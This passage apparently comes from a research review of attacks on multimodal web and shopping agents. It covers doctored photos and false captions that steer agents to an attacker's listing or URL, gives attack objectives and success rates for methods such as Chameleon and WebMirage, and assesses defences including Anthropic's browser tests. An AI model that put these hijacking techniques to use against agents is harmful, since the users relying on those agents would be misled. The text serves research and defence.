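An attack also counts as stopped when the agent is misled by the false caption but fails to reach the attacker's goal because it clicks the wrong button, so the two-thirds figure overstates how often GPT-4o resisted.

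Comparing weights across attacks is also risky. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them carried the attack and 19% of runs succeeded, a ratio of one half, compared with a third for the captioner attack. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the model trusts its own captions more, because the CLIP attack aims at short false descriptions, while the captioner attack can plant whole paragraphs of instructions. The altered photo also reaches the policy model through the screenshot, so some of the 19% may not have depended on the caption.

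### Agents that check their own work

Developers often add a component that reviews what the policy model does. Wu and colleagues tested two such designs, reflexion and tree search, both with GPT-4o and captions. In reflexion, an evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and decides whether the agent did what the user wanted. If not, it writes a critique and the policy model tries again, with a limit of two attempts. In tree search, the policy model proposes up to three actions at each step, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the one the search selects.

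The researchers gave each component either true captions or the attacker's false ones.

| Which component received false captions | Evaluator | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

Without any checker, the rate was 31%. A checker with true captions therefore lowered it, and one with false captions raised it.

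The edge weights show how this happened with the evaluator. The agent met the attacker's goal in 31% of first attempts. With true captions, the evaluator still approved more than half of these (18% of all runs), and second attempts added another 7%. With false captions, it approved them in 21% of all runs. It also rejected some benign attempts and wrote critiques that pushed the policy model towards the attacker's goal, and second attempts then added 15%.

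Tree search also makes the agent vulnerable because it considers actions that the policy model wouldn't normally choose, and a misled value function can give one of them the highest score. The attacker succeeded this way in 8% of runs even when the policy model itself had true captions.

Wu and colleagues describe the attacked checker as a worst case, in which the attacker has adapted to its presence, but their simulation only gives the checker the same kind of false caption as the policy model. If both components use one captioner, a single altered photo affects both, and the seller doesn't need to know that the checker exists. Protecting the checker takes deliberate design, such as giving it information that doesn't come from the seller's photo.

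The changes are modest. Across 200 tasks, a drop from 31% to 25% is about 12 tasks and a rise from 31% to 36% is about 10, so random variation could account for part of the changes. The results for both designs moved in the same directions, which makes the pattern more believable than either result alone. The abstract gives the effects as relative changes (22% and 17% lower with a clean checker, 15% and 20% higher with an attacked one), which don't exactly match the rounded rates.

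According to the 2026 survey, adding reasoning steps makes agents less robust, at least in the configurations tested. The survey omits that this result depends on whether the checker had true captions. When it did, the same extra steps helped.

### Prompts, paraphrasing and separate captions

Wu and colleagues tested four defences on GPT-4o with an open captioner, where the captioner attack had succeeded in 31% of runs. They first told the model, in a system prompt, to trust the images when text and images disagreed and to ignore planted instructions. This didn't help, and neither did a stricter prompt to stop immediately if it noticed a contradiction or a planted instruction.

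Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the page's untrusted text before the policy model read it. The rate fell to 27.5%, a difference of about seven tasks. Paraphrasing can make a message in capital letters less forceful, but a faithful paraphrase keeps any false claims, such as a caption that describes a black motorcycle as red.

The fourth defence cut the success of captioner attacks to near zero. Before the policy model chooses an action, the software sends each picture on the page separately to the backbone model for a new caption, and replaces the original caption if the two conflict. The prompts had called for a similar comparison, but the model had to make it from a screenshot of the whole page, in which the pictures were small.

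Having GPT-4o write its own captions requires an extra model call for every picture, and 70% of the pages in the study had more than ten. It also gives the attacker a reason to switch to the CLIP attack, which corrupted 38% of those captions. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that the attacker could succeed in at most 38% of runs, though a stronger attack than their CLIP attack could exceed that limit. Attacks can also avoid captions altogether. Han and colleagues demonstrated one in 2026 that still succeeded 90.5% of the time against this defence.

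## Whether the attacks work on changing pages and against newer models

A perturbation computed for one version of a page may fail on the next, because a seller who uploads a doctored photo can't choose what the site puts next to it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com showed the same picture in different places, among different products and banners.

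The Chameleon attack uses a picture designed for pages that the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker is an ordinary user of a shop, social network or music service who wants any agent that views the picture to open a web address the attacker has chosen.

### Training a picture on simulated pages

Chameleon needs thousands of realistic pages, so the researchers built a simulator. GPT-4o turned each site's HTML into a template, replacing the products, prices and posts with placeholders but keeping the layout. The researchers also collected an average of more than 5,000 real items per site. At each training step, the simulator fills the template with random items, places the attacker's picture among them and takes a screenshot. A second model writes a request that a user might make on that page.

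The attack still tended to fail when other parts of the page drew the model's attention. Attention weights are numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's output. Chameleon therefore minimises

L = L_CE + λ (Ā_out / Ā_in), with λ = 0.3

L_CE falls as the model's output gets closer to the attacker's command. Ā_in is the average attention weight on the attacker's picture, and Ā_out is the average on the rest of the screenshot.

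The researchers tested four open models on 1,200 screenshots from each of six simulated sites. These are the average attack success rates (ASR).

| Model | Picture trained without a page | Picture trained on 12 handmade pages | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

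Zhang and colleagues call the older methods' rates "near-zero", which is a little strong, because a shop would have a serious problem if one uploaded photo could hijack 11% of the agents that saw it. The method in the first column is a standard projected-gradient attack modelled on Wu and colleagues' work, so it doesn't directly test their captioner or CLIP attacks. All the rates are conservative, because an extra space or a "www" in the agent's command counted as a failed attack.

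The simulated pages contributed more than the attention term. Replacing them with 100 manually collected screenshots during training lowered Chameleon's average from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. Removing the attention term lowered it only to 28.0% and 42.6%.

The test pages came from the same simulator as the training pages and used the same templates, with different pictures and requests. The results therefore show that the attack can still work when its position and the content around it change, but not whether it works on a redesigned site. The researchers also ran one agent from start to finish on a copy of a music site. They asked it to open the first recommended playlist, and it went to the attacker's promotional page instead. The attack can therefore work on a running agent, but one task is too few to estimate a success rate.

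### Re-testing the 2024 attacks

Han and colleagues compared EIA, VWA-Adv and Chameleon with their own attack, WebMirage. They tested the attacks on two screenshot-based agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, using 13 public sites including Amazon and Airbnb, and on two versions of the VisualWebArena agent, using VisualWebArena's shopping site. On the public sites, they swapped in the doctored picture inside their own browser, so it never reached the sites or their users.

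Each attack had to make the agent click on the attacker's item, and only clicks that the browser executed counted.

| Attack | SeeAct | WebVoyager | VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | VisualWebArena, numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 6.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| VWA-Adv | 14.5% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Chameleon | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| WebMirage | 90.0% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

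WebMirage averages 91.9%. All these figures come from page layouts that the researchers had used to prepare the pictures. On unseen layouts of the public sites, VWA-Adv fell to between 0% and 5.5%, and Chameleon never exceeded 12.5%. WebMirage lost between 1.6 and 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of site.

WebMirage owes part of its success to the way it handles labels, which can change each time a page is rendered. At each training step, it puts the picture in a random position *k* among the listings, fills the other positions with random competing pictures *z*, and rebuilds the agent's list of labels. It then looks for a perturbation δ that works on average across all these pages:

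minimise E_{k,z} [ L(I(x + δ, k, z), q_k, y_k) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Here *I* is the screenshot containing the altered photo *x* + δ, and *q_k* is the accompanying text, including the labels. *y_k* is the response that clicks on the attacker's item on that page, and L measures how far the model is from producing it. Han and colleagues' version of Chameleon, by contrast, used one fixed command as its training target. If that command was "click 3", the agent would click on somebody else's item when the attacker's item became number 7.

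WebMirage also trains the picture to control only the parts of the model's response that reach the browser, such as the element's label and the word "CLICK". The researchers identified these parts by tracing the agent's code. Leaving out the rest shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The success rate without this change was already far above Chameleon's 17.4%, which suggests that tracking the labels and varying the page account for most of the gap between the two attacks.

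Small pictures remain harder to exploit. In a separate test, WebMirage succeeded 62.8% of the time when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%. Its worst results on the public sites were on Care.com, and the researchers note that listings there often use smaller thumbnails.

### How fair the comparison is

The EIA result has little bearing on data theft, because Han and colleagues replaced the hidden field with an instruction in a listing's text that told the agent to buy that item whatever the user had asked for. They based the wording on the visible-text variant of EIA that tried to steal the user's full request, which had succeeded at most 16% of the time. Their success rate of 4.8–9.6%, on a different task, is much closer to that 16% than to the hidden field's 70%.

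The researchers also had to change VWA-Adv because SeeAct and WebVoyager have no separate captioner. They optimized the image on a single screenshot to make the model's stated reasoning favour the attacker's item. In Wu and colleagues' original attack, the captioner receives each photo by itself, so moving the listing shouldn't change the caption. The 0–5.5% result on unseen layouts therefore doesn't show that reordering a page defeats the captioner attack.

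The VisualWebArena tests did include a captioner, but VWA-Adv succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 31% against GPT-4o in the original study. CogVLM, an older open model, chose the actions in these tests. It may have been worse at following the planted captions, or the captions may not have carried the attacker's message, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

WebMirage also had a large advantage because its attacker has the model's parameters and the agent's code, neither of which EIA needs. All six models in its main tests were open, including LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3 Vision and Qwen2-VL. A picture trained on one model worked 81.2–93.5% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5–23.8% on other model families. Chameleon's pictures transferred moderately between models derived from Qwen2-VL and not at all between those models and LLaVA.

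A third attack with a confusingly similar name shows the same weakness. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran SeeAct with open models, including the newer Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-Multimodal. They altered only an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertisement. With access to the model's parameters, they hijacked both of SeeAct's stages in 70.2–97.2% of tasks. Images trained on LLaVA succeeded in only 8.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 13.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plain written instruction worked more often on GPT-5.4, succeeding in 13.5% of tasks.

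Dai and colleagues also report rates of 3.0% and 1.8% for EIA on these two proprietary models. But they left out EIA's changes to the DOM, so they didn't test the hidden field that makes EIA distinctive. Their own attack became less effective when the agent used a different screen resolution, which an advertiser can't control. They suggest fixing this by training on randomly resized screenshots.

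### Defences tested in 2026

Han and colleagues tried several defences against WebMirage. Clean-task accuracy is the share of tasks the agent got right with the defence on and no attack.

| Defence | Clean-task accuracy | WebMirage's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
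| WebSentinel | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| WebGuard | 100% | 91.9% |

WebSentinel checks a page's text for planted instructions, so it has little to detect when the attack is a doctored photo that adds no text. WebGuard assesses whether a proposed action is risky, but it also has little to detect because clicking on a motorcycle listing is normal for a shopping agent.

Noise worked far better against Chameleon than against WebMirage. When Zhang and colleagues added noise of up to 8/255 to uploaded pictures, Chameleon's success rate on the social network RedNote fell from 60.8% to 11.8% with LLaVA and from 26.4% to 1.1% with OS-Atlas. WebMirage's success rate was still 81.4% with the same amount of noise, so a site that tested this defence only on Chameleon would overestimate it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the noise visibly spoiled the pictures, which matters to a site that sells photographs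 or art.

Their other defences had little effect. A prompt telling the agent to ignore malicious instructions lowered LLaVA's rate on RedNote from 60.75% to 60.21%. A second model that checked each action before the browser executed it lowered OS-Atlas's rate on the music site from 43.8% to 36.4%, but it also blocked some legitimate actions.

Random labels reduced attack success the most. WebMirage trains an image to make the agent output the label on the attacker's item, so Han and colleagues replaced simple labels such as "A" with new random six-character codes at every step. On SeeAct's retail tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but clean-task accuracy also fell, from 100% to 15.9%.

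Those two drops are nearly the same size. With random labels, the attack's success rate was about three-quarters of an undisturbed agent's accuracy. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from agents that could no longer use the labels at all. Han and colleagues suggest training models to handle random labels, but they don't know whether the protection would last. The defence would be worth retesting with stronger models, which might copy a six-character code easily.

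### Anthropic's browser tests

The strongest attacks above require a model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for proprietary models. Evidence about commercial browser agents therefore comes largely from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) describes a test with 129 browser environments that the model hadn't encountered in training. Each contains an attack that the agent is certain to see, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

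Anthropic ran the test in its Claude Cowork product, once without safeguards and once with "auto mode", which combines a filter that flags suspicious incoming content with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, citing the card, reports that the attack success rate for browser agents was zero across the 129 scenarios. The article presents this as evidence of near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, but that software always runs with at least the filter, so the zero is best read as a result for the model and its safeguards together.

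A success rate above zero depends on whether the test counts attempts or scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios. In a test where the models operated a graphical interface, the success rate per attempt was 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5. At least one attack succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in 1 for Opus 5.

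The rate per attempt is more relevant to a seller with one listing, while the scenario count is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact situation they will face, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. Both points suggest that these tests are harder than normal use.

Anthropic also tested its own and competitors' models on 1,130 attacks from a public competition. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The competitors' models ran through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards, so Anthropic protecting only its own models probably doesn't explain the gap.

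These tests cover only part of what EIA and VWA-Adv do. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the material an agent processes. This definition covers the sentence beside EIA's hidden field, as well as planted text and false captions that tell an agent what to do, but not illusioning, such as a photo that makes a black motorcycle look red. The description of the 129 environments mentions neither perturbed images nor deceptive form fields, and an attack "viewed via screenshots" could be visible text on the page. Anthropic separately describes an earlier test of its Chrome extension that also used an attacker combining known prompt injection techniques.

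Opus 5's results are therefore good evidence of progress against planted instructions, but they don't show whether the model would recognise the motorcycle's true colour.

### What frontier models see in an altered picture

Frontier models can still badly misread an altered picture when they receive it by itself. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photos so that models would describe a completely different target picture. They needed no access to the models under attack. They prepared each photo using three public CLIP models, which took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

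Their method, O-Attack, resembles Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack, but aims for a target picture as well as a false description. Earlier attacks usually compared only the final embeddings, whereas O-Attack also uses the layers just before them, where pictures and text are already well aligned. It randomly switches off parts of the CLIP models during training and penalises perturbations that work much better on some models or crops than on others. Both steps make the perturbation less likely to depend on one model's quirks.

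With a limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 77.2% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 81.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Halving the limit to 8/255 lowered the average success rate across six commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

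An attack counted as successful here if the model's descriptions of the altered photo and the target picture scored above 0.5 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model gave the score and was told to ignore minor details. This standard is fairly loose. When the researchers altered a photo of a motorboat so that models would describe it as sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha logo from the original photo.

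The altered images also changed models' decisions in content moderation. Nie and colleagues asked models whether images contained violence, sexual content or other unsafe material. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%.

In Wu and colleagues' best defence, a shopping agent sends each listing photo to its backbone model separately, which creates similar conditions for the attacker. O-Attack's results suggest that Wu and colleagues' 38% ceiling on successful attacks is now too low, although the two studies measured success differently.

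Based on Wu and colleagues' tests with small pictures and truthful text, an agent that sees the photo only as part of a page should be harder to fool. Nie and colleagues didn't test agents or web pages. The closest measurement is Dai and colleagues' 8.4% with GPT-5.4, but they trained their pictures on a single LLaVA model to produce one specific action. A picture that only has to make a black motorcycle look red might transfer better, because the agent would choose the wrong listing while trying to do what the user asked.
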